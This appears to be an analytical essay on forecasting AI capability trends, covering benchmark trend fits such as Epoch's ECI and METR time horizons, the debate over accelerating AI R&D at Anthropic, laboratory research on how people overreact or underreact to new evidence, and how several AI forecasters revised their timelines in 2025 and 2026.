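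To imitate real forecasting, Epoch fitted each curve to the models released up to some date, measured its errors on later models, then added one more model and repeated the process. The main measure was the error over the next six months. The pair of lines did best on three of the four scales: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual scales, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

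In Epoch AI's later fit, from September 2026, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and the line for other models was at 132.6. This 4.7-point jump equaled almost nine months of progress at the old rate. The reasoning line rose about 14 points a year and the other line about 6, so the faster growth added as much as the jump within about seven months. A forecaster who had corrected only for the jump in late 2024 would have done well for one or two releases and then underestimated scores by a growing margin.

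A single straight line fit best on the fourth scale, which was built from a machine-learning coding benchmark called WeirdML. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect. The three scales on which progress did speed up lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. The models were also sorted into two kinds with hindsight. In October 2024 a forecaster could have made the same split, but would have had almost no data for fitting the second line.

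### How many models it takes to measure a new slope

The error in a slope depends on how far apart in time the models are as well as on how many there are. If each score has a typical error of *s*, the typical error of the fitted slope is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum (t_i-\bar t)^2}}$$

where the *t* values are the release dates and *t̄* is their average. Spreading the same number of models over twice the time halves the error. Doubling the number of models within the same period cuts it by only about 30%.

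The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which set the ECI record in June 2026, implies a typical error of about two points. The table is based on that error and on the assumptions that a new record is set every two months and that the old trend line is known exactly.

| Months after the break | New records | Error in new slope if a jump is allowed (points a year) | Error if a jump is ruled out (points a year) |
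|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 17.0 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 3 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 6 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

If growth doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, a forecaster would need to estimate the change with an error of no more than about 7 points a year, half the change, to see it clearly. That takes eight months if the forecaster allows for a jump in the frontier as well, but only four assuming there was none. An early announcement of faster growth therefore depends heavily on the assumption that there was no jump, which deserves more scrutiny than the width of the interval.

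### The acceleration at Anthropic

The largest recent dispute of this kind is about Anthropic. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that scores on the company's internal index, AECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing scores for released and unreleased models, along with data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

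The interval leaves out uncertainty about how to do the analysis. Depending on how METR treated the benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no change, to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

Epoch's public scores show a similar gap. For the 13 reasoning models, from any developer, that set records up to June 2026, lines fitted separately before and after October 2025 rise by about 14 and 18 points a year, a ratio of 1.3. Even with the break date fixed in advance, two lines improve on a single line's BIC by less than 3 points, which is weaker support than the 2024 break had. The increase is larger for Anthropic's models alone. Their best score rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 24 a year until Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That ratio of 1.9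 is based on only three scores.

nostalgebraist offers an explanation for the gap. OpenAI's models sped up roughly twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, and each company in turn led the field after its own break. The industry's frontier did not double its speed twice. On this reading, Anthropic's break could be the same gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later.

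METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. If AI systems are speeding up the research itself, other developers with similar systems should speed up too. If the acceleration instead came from reasoning training arriving late at Anthropic, the company's trend line would be steeper but still straight, and other developers would be unaffected.

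Outsiders can do little to decide between them, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said the redacted details were confidential and might help its competitors advance faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing, but it says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. A forecaster can use the published AECI scores as data, but the finding about causes is closer to a well-informed expert opinion.

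#### A refit with a jump

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored so far above its predecessors that it might account for much of the acceleration by itself. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the release, cites leaked information that Mythos is a new tier of models larger than Opus. If extra computing power caused the gain, progress might slow again as computing power returns to its trend.

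dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tested this idea by using Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's graph with different trend lines. Leaving out the smaller Sonnet models, a jump at Mythos Preview plus a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the points well. Because researchers need time to put a better model to use, dprkay also tried starting the faster growth ten weeks later, and the ratio rose to 1.69.

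METR uses unreleased models to argue that a jump alone doesn't explain the data. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. After such a step, later models should follow a line parallel to the old trend, but Anthropic's internal models continue to move further from it. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. METR is also confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but dprkay points out that this might rule out only a compute-driven change of slope, not a one-off increase in model size.

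The refit is closer to METR's conclusion than to a pure jump. METR's newer trend rises by 29 AECI points a year, which implies a rise of about 15 points a year before the break. Multiplying 15 by dprkay's ratio of 1.63 gives about 25 points over the next year, compared with 29 under METR's trend and 15 if there was only a jump. The 1.63 ratio is also inside METR's interval. The two ratios do not measure quite the same thing, because the refit's "before" period includes models released between October 2025 and Mythos Preview.

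The choice of models to include in the fit matters about as much as the choice of curve. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the slope for the remaining recent models was 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos. Both slopes can't continue for long, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. The smaller models may be improving faster because Anthropic can now train them on the larger models' output, which would let them catch up once and then slow down. Scores can also differ considerably between model families. In Epoch's public data, Claude Fable 5 scored 4.7 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which came out 12 days earlier. A break in the trend that coincides with a new family may therefore be partly due to a change in which models are being compared.

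A real change of slope may also be temporary. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing to maintain the new pace. If that help rose once and then stopped improving, growth would drift back towards its old rate, leaving the frontier on a higher trend line, much as after a level shift.

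### Forecasts checked against later models

A more direct way to test a trend is to forecast the performance of models left out of the fit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports such a test on models released after October 2024. This cut-off is demanding because the first reasoning models had appeared only weeks earlier.

On Epoch's current scores, six models set the record between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1-mini in September 2024. A straight line fitted to them at that point would have risen by about 5 points a year and given 136 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. Including older models raises the slope to 8.3 points a year, Epoch's estimate for the period before the break, but the forecast would still have been about 9 points below the later trend. The data already included the first reasoning model, but one high score at the end of a short series could not show that the growth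 rate had changed.

The same paper used data up to late 2025 to make a real forecast of frontier growth, which was 0.55 units a year on its own scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). In that version of the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The ECI sets these models at 130 and 150, so one unit is about 24 ECI points and the forecast is about 13 ECI points a year.

The third forecast in the table is Epoch's line for reasoning models, fitted to data from 1 September 2026.

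| Forecast | Model forecast | Forecast ECI | Actual ECI | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the six records up to September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 136 | 150 | 14 |
| Growth rate from *A Rosetta Stone*, starting at GPT-5 | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 166.5 | 174 | 7.5 |
| Epoch's line for reasoning models | Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 168 | 174 | 6 |

All three forecasts were too low, but the choice of dates exaggerates the pattern. The frontier rises in steps, so a forecast looks worst on the day a model sets a new record and much better just before. At the end of August 2026, the highest score in Epoch's data was still the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 got in June, while the forecast had risen to 165, which was 2.5 points too high. In November, the same forecast was 6 points too low. A fair test averages the error over every day as well as over releases,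 as Epoch did when it compared eight curves.

Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, is about five months ahead of the trend line. Its score is at the top of Epoch's 90% range for that date, 164.4 to 173.9. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart call the jump notable but "just one data point." The previous record, 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, adds a little evidence because it was also above the line, which does not reach 169 until December. An above-trend score from a second company fits an industry-wide speed-up slightly better than a speed-up at Anthropic alone.

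Two high scores still aren't enough to determine a new slope. The frontier has risen at 27 points a year since Claude Fable 5 in June, nearly twice the trend, but at 22 since GPT-5.5 Pro in April and 21 since GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. The 27-point rate comes from starting just before a summer in which no model set a record. Raising the slope somewhat, to 20 points a year, would be defensible, but forecasting 27 would treat the pause and recovery as a new trend.

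### S-curves and exponentials

Growth that is speeding up could also be the steep part of a curve that will soon flatten. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 frontier models in METR's data. The curve's inflection point, where growth in minutes starts to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. They concluded that a plateau was at least as plausible as continued exponential growth.

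They also fitted a model in which the horizon is the product of two parts:

$$\text{horizon} = \gamma_1 \times \text{base} \times (1 + \gamma_2 \times \text{reasoning})$$

Each part follows its own S-curve. The base part passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the fit placed the reasoning part's in June 2026. Multiplying staggered S-curves can produce a long stretch that looks exponential, because a new technology takes off as the previous one levels out. Ge and colleagues prove that the product flattens after the last component passes its inflection point, unless another breakthrough arrives.

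The simple S-curve matched the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, or typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But Ge and colleagues measured these errors on the same models they had used for the fit, and they note that the two methods minimise different errors, so the comparison is not like for like. Measuring errors in minutes also gives nearly all the weight to the most recent models. An error of 15 minutes is about 10% for a model with a horizon of two and a half hours, but several times the horizon of an early GPT-4. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% error counts the same for either model.

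Later scores rule out this particular S-curve. An S-curve is at half its final height at its inflection point. METR's best scores in mid-2025 were between one and a half and two hours, so the ceiling was between three and four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had already scored almost five hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the ceiling. The curve also implied that the doubling time was twice its early value by June 2025. The doubling time for METR's latest suite, TH2, is instead about 3.6 months.

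There has been less time to test the two-part model. It projected a slowdown from around June 2026, but the frontier has grown faster on the ECI in the five months since. That is a short period, and Ge and colleagues say they did not intend a rigorous forecast of their own.

These failures do not rule out a higher ceiling, because the early part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. The two differ by only 0.15 doublings when the frontier is at a tenth of its ceiling, by 0.4 at a quarter, and by one full doubling at half. One doubling is about the typical error in Opus 4.6's score, so a single score with that much error could reveal a plateau only once the frontier was about halfway to it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the same limit applies to their own argument, writing that data alone can't rule out either alternative. A forecaster who expects a plateau therefore needs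 a reason from outside the trend, such as a shortage of computing power.

Epoch AI reported at the end of 2025 that developers did not think they could keep expanding reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding successful attempts) at the same rate for more than one or two years. It suggested that the exceptional growth of 2024 and 2025 could soon slow. The early 2026 commentary that inferred tenfold yearly growth from TH1.1 gave a similar argument, with a guess that growth would slow during 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027.

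The slowdown has not yet shown up. A doubling time of 3.6 months still means tenfold growth a year, while a return to seven-month doublings would mean only 3.3-fold growth. TH2 is a new scale, but the change of scale would have to hide a very large difference for growth to have returned to the old rate. The forecast of a full return to that rate in 2027 could still come true.

Measures of everyday work may not follow the same trend as benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI and METR scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, a gap of about five doublings. Much of that gap could be a difference of scale, since the companies' tasks are messier than METR's.

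Naam also found that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolation did. A fixed difference in difficulty between two sets of tasks would not explain the slower growth. Four months at one company can't establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to apply a faster benchmark slope directly to forecasts of how much real work AI will do.

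## What experiments show about how people revise forecasts

Forecasters often cannot tell from trend data alone whether a surprise was a lasting change or noise, so they have to use judgment. Psychologists and economists have studied this kind of judgment in the laboratory, where they can calculate the best possible answer and compare people's answers with it.

### Telling a real change from noise

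Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, had people watch a computer draw balls, at first from an urn with mostly red ones. Before each draw, there was a small chance that the computer would switch permanently to an urn with mostly blue balls. After each ball, participants estimated the probability that the switch had happened.

The correct probability of a switch depends on the colours drawn, how much the urns differ and how often switches occur. Suppose the first ball is blue. If the urns are split 60/40 and the chance of a switch is 2%, the odds of a switch are (0.02/0.98) × 1.5, a probability of about 3%. If the urns are split 90/10 and the chance is 20%, the odds are (0.2/0.8) × 9, a probability of about 69%.

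In the first experiment, 40 people at the University of Chicago each saw 18 sequences of ten balls and earned more money for accurate estimates. The split and the chance of a switch stayed on the screen throughout. The 12 combinations covered splits from 60/40 to 90/10 and chances from 2% to 20%. Massey and Wu then estimated which values of the split and the chance would best explain the answers.

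| | True values | Values that fit the answers |
|---|---|---|
| How much likelier a blue ball is from the blue urn | 1.5, 3 and 9 times | 2.1, 2.8 and 5.6 times |
| Chance of a switch before each draw | 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% | 3.4%, 5.8%, 7.1% and 10% |

Participants noticed the differences between settings but adjusted for them much too little. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, because people respond mainly to the latest signal and give too little weight to the noise and instability of the system that produced it. They therefore tend to overreact in noisy, stable settings and underreact in clear, changeable ones. This prediction is relative, so someone who underreacts in every setting still fits it if they underreact least in the noisy, stable ones. In this experiment, the typical response to a blue ball was too small in 11 of the 12 settings.

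A second experiment, with 32 students, paired sequences that looked like a switch with systems in which switches were rare and the colors were weak evidence of one. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones look like a switch, while red, red, blue, red, blue, red does not. But the probability of a switch is 41% in both cases if the first sequence comes from a system with a 60/40 color split and a 5% chance of switching, and the second from a system with an 80/20 split and a 15% chance. Across nine such settings, participants again gave too much weight to the sequence and too little to the system.

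In the third experiment, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball, earning 9 cents for each correct answer. They were right 64% of the time, compared with 69% for the best strategy, and changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. In the noisiest, most stable setting, they first predicted blue when the true probability of a switch was only 11% on average. In the clearest, most changeable setting, they waited until it was 90%.

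The 11% figure is the stronger evidence. In the clear setting, a single blue ball raises the probability from well below 50% to at least 70%, so even a perfect forecaster would switch only once the probability was well above 50%. Nothing comparable explains why people switched so early in the noisy setting.

### The gain people use in demand forecasts

Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand forecasting behavior*, tested system neglect on a task closer to benchmark forecasting. Participants saw a product's past demand and forecast the next value. Each value included temporary noise, and in some conditions the underlying level also moved permanently between periods. The demand series follow the local level model, so the ideal gain for each condition is known exactly.

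In *Replication Report for “Demand Forecasting Behavior”*, Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023) repeated two of the original study's six conditions online with 274 students at two universities. The original study had 43 people in each of these two conditions.

| Condition | Ideal gain | Original study | Texas at Dallas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level never moves | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
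| Shifts four times as large as the noise | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

In experiments where the underlying level never changed, people still adjusted their next forecast by about a third of the gap between their last forecast and the result. When nearly all of that gap reflected a real change in the level, they adjusted by only 70 to 80% of it.

Kremer and colleagues found that the bias reduces accuracy more in stable settings than in unstable ones. Under the local level model, a forecaster who steadily used the original study's gains, and made no other mistakes, would have typical forecast errors about 11% above the minimum in the stable condition and about 3% above it in the unstable one. The increase is smaller in the unstable condition because the next shift causes most of the error there, whatever gain the forecaster uses.

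### Weak and strong evidence

A related explanation for over- and underreaction is that people know which way the evidence points but not how strong it is, so they treat all evidence as moderately strong. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested this with 500 people and two decks of cards, one with more diamonds and the other with more spades. Participants saw one card from a randomly chosen deck and estimated the probability that it came from each deck.

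The strength of the evidence is the amount by which the card should change the log-odds. On average, the answers followed

$$\text{perceived strength} = 0.88 \times (\text{true strength})^{0.76}$$

If 55% of one deck and 45% of the other are diamonds, drawing a diamond should raise the probability that it came from the first deck from 50% to 55%. The formula gives 56.5%, so people treat the card as about 30% stronger evidence than it is. With decks that are 90% and 10% diamonds, the right answer is 90% and the formula gives 83%. Overreaction turns into underreaction when the right answer is about 64%. For the weakest cards, people reacted more than twice as strongly as they should have. When the two decks were identical, 96% of people answered exactly 50%, so the overreaction wasn't simply a dislike of giving that answer.

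The bias was larger among people whose answers were less consistent, and it shrank with practice. People also reacted less to several cards than to one card that gave the same total evidence.

Basketball fans showed the same pattern without being given numbers for the strength of the evidence. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 of them how a made or missed shot changed each team's chance of winning, and compared their answers with estimates from a calculator based on past games. A basket can change those chances much more late in a game than early on. The fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the proper weight and fourth-quarter shots less than two thirds of it.

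In markets with real money at stake, the correct probability can't be calculated, so the researchers used a test that doesn't require it. The test compares how much a market's probability moves with how much its uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability *p*, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*). If a market goes from 50% to 60% and back, movement is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, but uncertainty starts and ends at 0.25. If prices respond correctly to news, the average movement over many events must equal the average fall in uncertainty. More movement than that is a sign of overreaction.

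The test covered about 260,000 sporting events and 955 expiry dates for options on the S&P 500 share index. In all five sports, prices moved too much early in the game and too little late. In basketball, this switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to when it came for the fans. Option prices moved too much until about two weeks before expiry. Prices also depend on traders' attitudes to risk, but adjusting for this made little difference.

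How people revise their beliefs also depends on what they are asked. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave people the same information and asked about either the hidden state or future outcomes. People underreacted when inferring the state and overreacted when revising forecasts. Massey and Wu's participants showed the same pattern. They were generally too cautious in judging whether a switch had occurred, but changed their predictions of the next ball too often. So a forecaster may be slow to accept that a trend has changed and still move the next forecast too far.

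### How companies adjust their forecasts

Laboratory participants know only what the experimenter shows them, but company forecasters often have information that a statistical model lacks, such as plans for a sales promotion. They adjust the model's forecasts to account for it.

*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) compared about 66,000 forecasts with actual sales at three manufacturers and a retailer. The manufacturers adjusted most of their forecasts, and the retailer adjusted about one in ten. The table gives absolute percentage errors before and after adjustment.

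| Adjustment | Mean error before | Mean error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1 | 39.6 | 20.2 | 17.6 |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9 | 26.6 | 20.7 | 15.7 |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1 | 64.9 | 21.2 | 43.2 |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 20.9 |

Downward adjustments helped on every measure. The manufacturers' upward adjustments improved the typical forecast slightly, but a few very bad ones raised the mean error. The retailer's upward adjustments doubled the error. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the published version of the study, attributes the difference to a general bias towards optimism.

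The manufacturers' upward adjustments usually had some basis but were too large. The median forecast was 9.8% too low before adjustment and 9.4% too high afterwards, so adjustments about half as large would have removed most of the bias. For the retailer's products, the median forecast was almost exactly right before upward adjustment and 39% too high afterwards.

Larger adjustments moved forecasts in the right direction more often than smaller ones. Among upward adjustments, 74% of the larger ones and 55% of the smaller ones did so at the manufacturers, compared with 61% and 36% at the retailer. Fildes and colleagues take size as a sign of how reliable the forecasters thought their information was, and suggest making no adjustment when it is unreliable. But the upward bias also tended to grow with the size of the adjustment. Forecasters could often tell when they had good information, but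 they still overestimated its effect.

The retailer's forecasters also made too little use of their own recent errors. In a regression that controlled for recent sales, their previous error predicted the next one with a weight of about 0.57 after upward adjustments. The weight would have been about zero if they had corrected for past errors. This may be partly because they had only provisional sales figures when they made the next forecast.

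*Information use in supply chain forecasting* suggests that harmful adjustments may come from paying too much attention to single past events, such as one earlier promotion. That promotion's result was partly chance, so it is weak evidence of how the next one will do.

### Small, frequent updates in forecasting tournaments

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied how 515 volunteers revised their forecasts in a four-year tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The volunteers gave probabilities for 481 geopolitical questions, such as whether a leader would still be in office on a given date, and could revise them at any time until the question closed.

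The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and changed the probability by 20 percentage points per revision. The most accurate forecasters revised more often and in smaller steps. The Brier score measures the squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better. The statistical model predicts a score of 0.36 for an average forecaster without training, 0.33 for one whose typical step is 10 points, and 0.39 for one whose typical step is 31 points. It also predicts a score of 0.33 for one who makes 2.8 forecasts per question instead of 1.7.

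The people who made small revisions had less to correct because their first forecasts were better, so their results don't show that everyone should make smaller revisions. Atanasov and colleagues tested revision size directly by recalculating each person's final forecasts as if every revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. The actual sizes were almost ideal. Revisions 20 to 30% larger would have improved the average score by only 0.3%, so if anything people were slightly too cautious.

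How often people revised their forecasts did not predict how accurate their first forecasts were, but it was the best predictor of how accurate their last ones were. This makes it more plausible that frequent revision itself helps, although people who revise often also read more of the news.

The tournament also included a randomised experiment in which about half the participants took a one-hour course on using base rates, combining sources and updating on new information. Their accuracy improved by roughly 8 to 10%. The researchers report in Scientific American that trained forecasters also made smaller and more frequent revisions. The course wasn't designed to produce any particular pattern of updating, so the smaller revisions may have come from better first forecasts here too.

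### What carries over to benchmark releases

None of these people were forecasting AI benchmarks, but a surprising score poses a similar problem. It is usually clear which way to revise the forecast (up, if the score is above the trend), but much less clear how strong the evidence is. Participants in the urn experiments gave too little weight to the noise and to how often switches occurred, even with the exact figures on the screen, whereas AI forecasters have to estimate both from a short series of scores.

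The resulting bias may be small for the level of the frontier. With noise as large as in Claude Opus 4.6's score (0.93 doublings) and real shifts of typically half a doubling, the ideal gain is about 0.41. A straight line between the two demand-forecasting conditions suggests that people would use a gain of 0.50 to 0.55, though this is a rough guess from two points. A gain in that range would raise the typical error in the level by only 2 to 5%.

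The risk of overreaction is greater for the slope. Lasting changes in the growth rate seem to be rare, and a few releases give a very poor estimate of that rate. People overreact most in stable, noisy settings like this, where overreaction also does the most harm. Once many models have confirmed a new slope, the evidence is strong, and the same experiments suggest that forecasters will then revise their forecasts too little.

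Forecasters may also give too little weight to a run of modest surprises. Two successive models that are each half a doubling above forecast can be as informative as one that is a full doubling above it, or more informative if their errors are independent. But the card experiment suggests that people will react more to the single large surprise.

Findings about forecast horizon are harder to apply to AI. *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) reports that surveys of economic and financial forecasts show more overreaction at long horizons and more underreaction at short ones. If AI forecasts followed this pattern, those for dates several years away would be the most likely to move too far after a release. However, a large revision to a long-range AI forecast is not necessarily an overreaction, because a real change in the growth rate matters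 more the further ahead one looks, whereas an early basket in a basketball game matters less as the game goes on.

AI forecasters also get far less practice than participants in the first urn experiment, who each judged 180 balls in one session and learned after every sequence whether and when the switch had happened. On the Epoch index, 17 models set records in the four years to December 2025, and at that rate 180 records would take more than 40 years. Forecasters may also never learn clearly whether a suspected break was real. Even with good feedback, people don't always improve. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) found that people improved significantly in some of 12 settings and hardly at all in others, depending heavily on how consistent the feedback was.

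Tournament forecasters also had more feedback, including regular scores and a ranking. Their questions typically stayed open for about three months and news arrived throughout, so frequent small revisions made sense. Benchmark evidence comes in larger pieces, with long gaps between. A forecaster who always revises in small steps will update too slowly after a precise, well-confirmed score, and revising every week adds nothing if no new evidence has appeared.

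Publicity probably makes system neglect worse, although none of these experiments varied it. Massey and Wu attribute the bias mainly to the signal being more prominent than the system that produces it. A model launch draws attention to the headline score, and much less to the confidence interval and the list of tasks. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, propose a model in which limited attention leads people to overreact when the environment is complex and the signals are noisy, and both conditions hold for a new frontier model.

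The company forecasters' upward bias is a poor guide to the direction of errors in AI forecasts. They were predicting sales of their own firms' products, and their optimism about those sales explains why raising a forecast did more harm than lowering it. A forecaster outside the AI companies has no such stake in a high score, and the trend forecasts tested on the Epoch index were too low when new records arrived. Being more skeptical of upward revisions would have made those errors worse.

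## How AI forecasters updated after releases in 2025 and 2026

A few AI forecasters publish their numbers and explain each change, so readers can check how much a model release changed a forecast and whether later models matched it.

### Ryan Greenblatt's two revisions

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, forecasts when AI could take over all research and development (R&D) at an AI company. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave this about a 25% chance of happening by the start of 2029 and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. That August, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered these estimates to about 15% and 45%.

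Greenblatt had thought it fairly plausible that a large expansion of reinforcement learning would bring the time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, 1.8 doublings short of that. This was a negative surprise for forecasters who had allowed for such a leap, but the score was not below the long-run trend and was a positive surprise for forecasters who had extended it.

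Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. But the 2025 data also fitted a one-time jump at o3 followed by growth near the old rate. Greenblatt's new forecast was a doubling every 170 days for about two years. In effect, this applied a gain of about 0.4 to the slope, since the forecast rate, in doublings per year, is that fraction of the way from the long-run rate to the 2025 rate.

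One reader asked whether this was too large a response to a single model, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run. Greenblatt replied below the post that most of the update did not come from GPT-5, and that its release was just an occasion to write up the year's evidence (Redwood Research, 2025).

Early in 2026 Greenblatt moved the other way. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives a chance of just under 30% for full automation by the end of 2028, almost double the previous 15%. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both been well above Greenblatt's expectations, but Greenblatt updated little on that alone, since some models will be fairly large jumps. Greenblatt updated more when Opus 4.6 then beat the raised expectations. This reasoning resembles the procedure of Castle, Doornik and Hendry, which responds fully only to a second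 miss in the same direction.

Besides the releases, Greenblatt's case rested on having seen AI systems complete programming projects that would take people months or years, and on expecting a large increase in training compute during 2026. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, calculated that METR's current trend would bring 80% reliability on month-long tasks only about six months sooner than Greenblatt had assumed in August. But Greenblatt's median for AI R&D moved by at least two years, from after the start of 2033 to early 2031. Most of that shift must have come from evidence other than the trend, or from a change in the question being forecast.

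Greenblatt's early 2031 median is for "AI R&D parity", the point at which a company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to 2020-era AI. Greenblatt calls this a somewhat weaker milestone than the one in earlier posts and gives it a 30% chance by the end of 2028. The forecast for full automation by the same date, where losing all the humans would slow work by only about 5%, is 26%. Comparing the old 15% with the new 30%, rather than with the 26%, would overstate the revision by more than a third.

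On the stricter definition, the forecast for the end of 2028 went from 25% to 15% and back to 26%. Its movement was 0.022 in the test that economists applied to betting markets, while its uncertainty rose slightly instead of falling. But the test applies only to averages over many forecasts, so this one record can't establish overreaction. Greenblatt also reports moving "a moderate amount" towards longer timelines within a single week, just from thinking more. Forecasts can therefore contain noise that doesn't come from the scores.

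METR's later results support the second revision. At 170 days per doubling, GPT-5's horizon would have grown to about 13 hours by autumn 2026. Faisal reports a horizon of a work week, or 40 hours, for models such as GPT-6 Astra, which is 1.6 doublings higher. Part of this gap comes from a change in the measurement scale. Starting from GPT-5's re-estimated score on TH1.1, the same growth rate gives 20 hours, which is one doubling below 40. The newest suite, TH2, may account for some of the remaining gap.

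### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

Cotra's forecast is easier to score because it has a date and a number. On 14 January 2026, the best measured horizon was about five hours, and extending the old trend gave a little under 20 hours for the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Opus 4.6 scored 12 hours in February, and on 5 March Cotra raised the year-end guess to over 100 hours.

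The year-end forecast rose by at least 2.1 doublings in response to a score about 0.9 doublings higher than expected. The January median implied growth from 5 hours to 24 in 13 months, which would have put the frontier at about 6.6 hours when Opus 4.6 came out. Adopting its 12-hour score in full adds 0.9 doublings to the year-end forecast. The other 1.2 come from forecasting faster growth, because reaching 100 hours from 12 by the end of December requires a doubling about every 3.5 months instead of every 5.8.

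Cotra did not take that slope from the last two scores, which would have implied a doubling time of two months. METR's chart had already shown fast growth since 2024, and agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months. Cotra also said the 12-hour figure should not be taken literally, but treated Opus 4.6 as confirming a speed-up that the January forecast had only partly allowed for.

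| Forecast or estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Old trend extended to the end of 2026 | a little under 20 hours |
| Cotra's January median | 24 hours |
| Cotra's January 80th percentile | 40 hours |
| Cotra's March guess | over 100 hours |
| Recent models in METR's November update | about 40 hours |
| The same, extended to the end of December | about 55 to 85 hours |

The last row assumes a doubling every 3.6 months, the rate reported for TH2. The row gives a range because GPT-6 Astra came out between the end of August and early November, and an earlier start leaves more time for growth. On these figures, the March guess was closer than the January median, though probably too high. Its slope was almost exactly right. The same trend run backwards puts the frontier at roughly 7 to 11 hours in early February, so Opus 4.6's 12 hours may have been a somewhat high starting point. These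 comparisons assume that TH2 and TH1.1 give similar scores to the same model.

The guess may also matter less than it seems to. Cotra points out that month-long projects are easier to split into parts than one-hour tasks. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage the others and make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this would fully work, but it would make the difference between 100 and 200 hours much less important than the difference between one and two hours.

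### The AI Futures Project in April

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and now maintains a simulation model of AI progress. For most of 2026 its main milestone was the "automated coder", meaning AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid 2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030.

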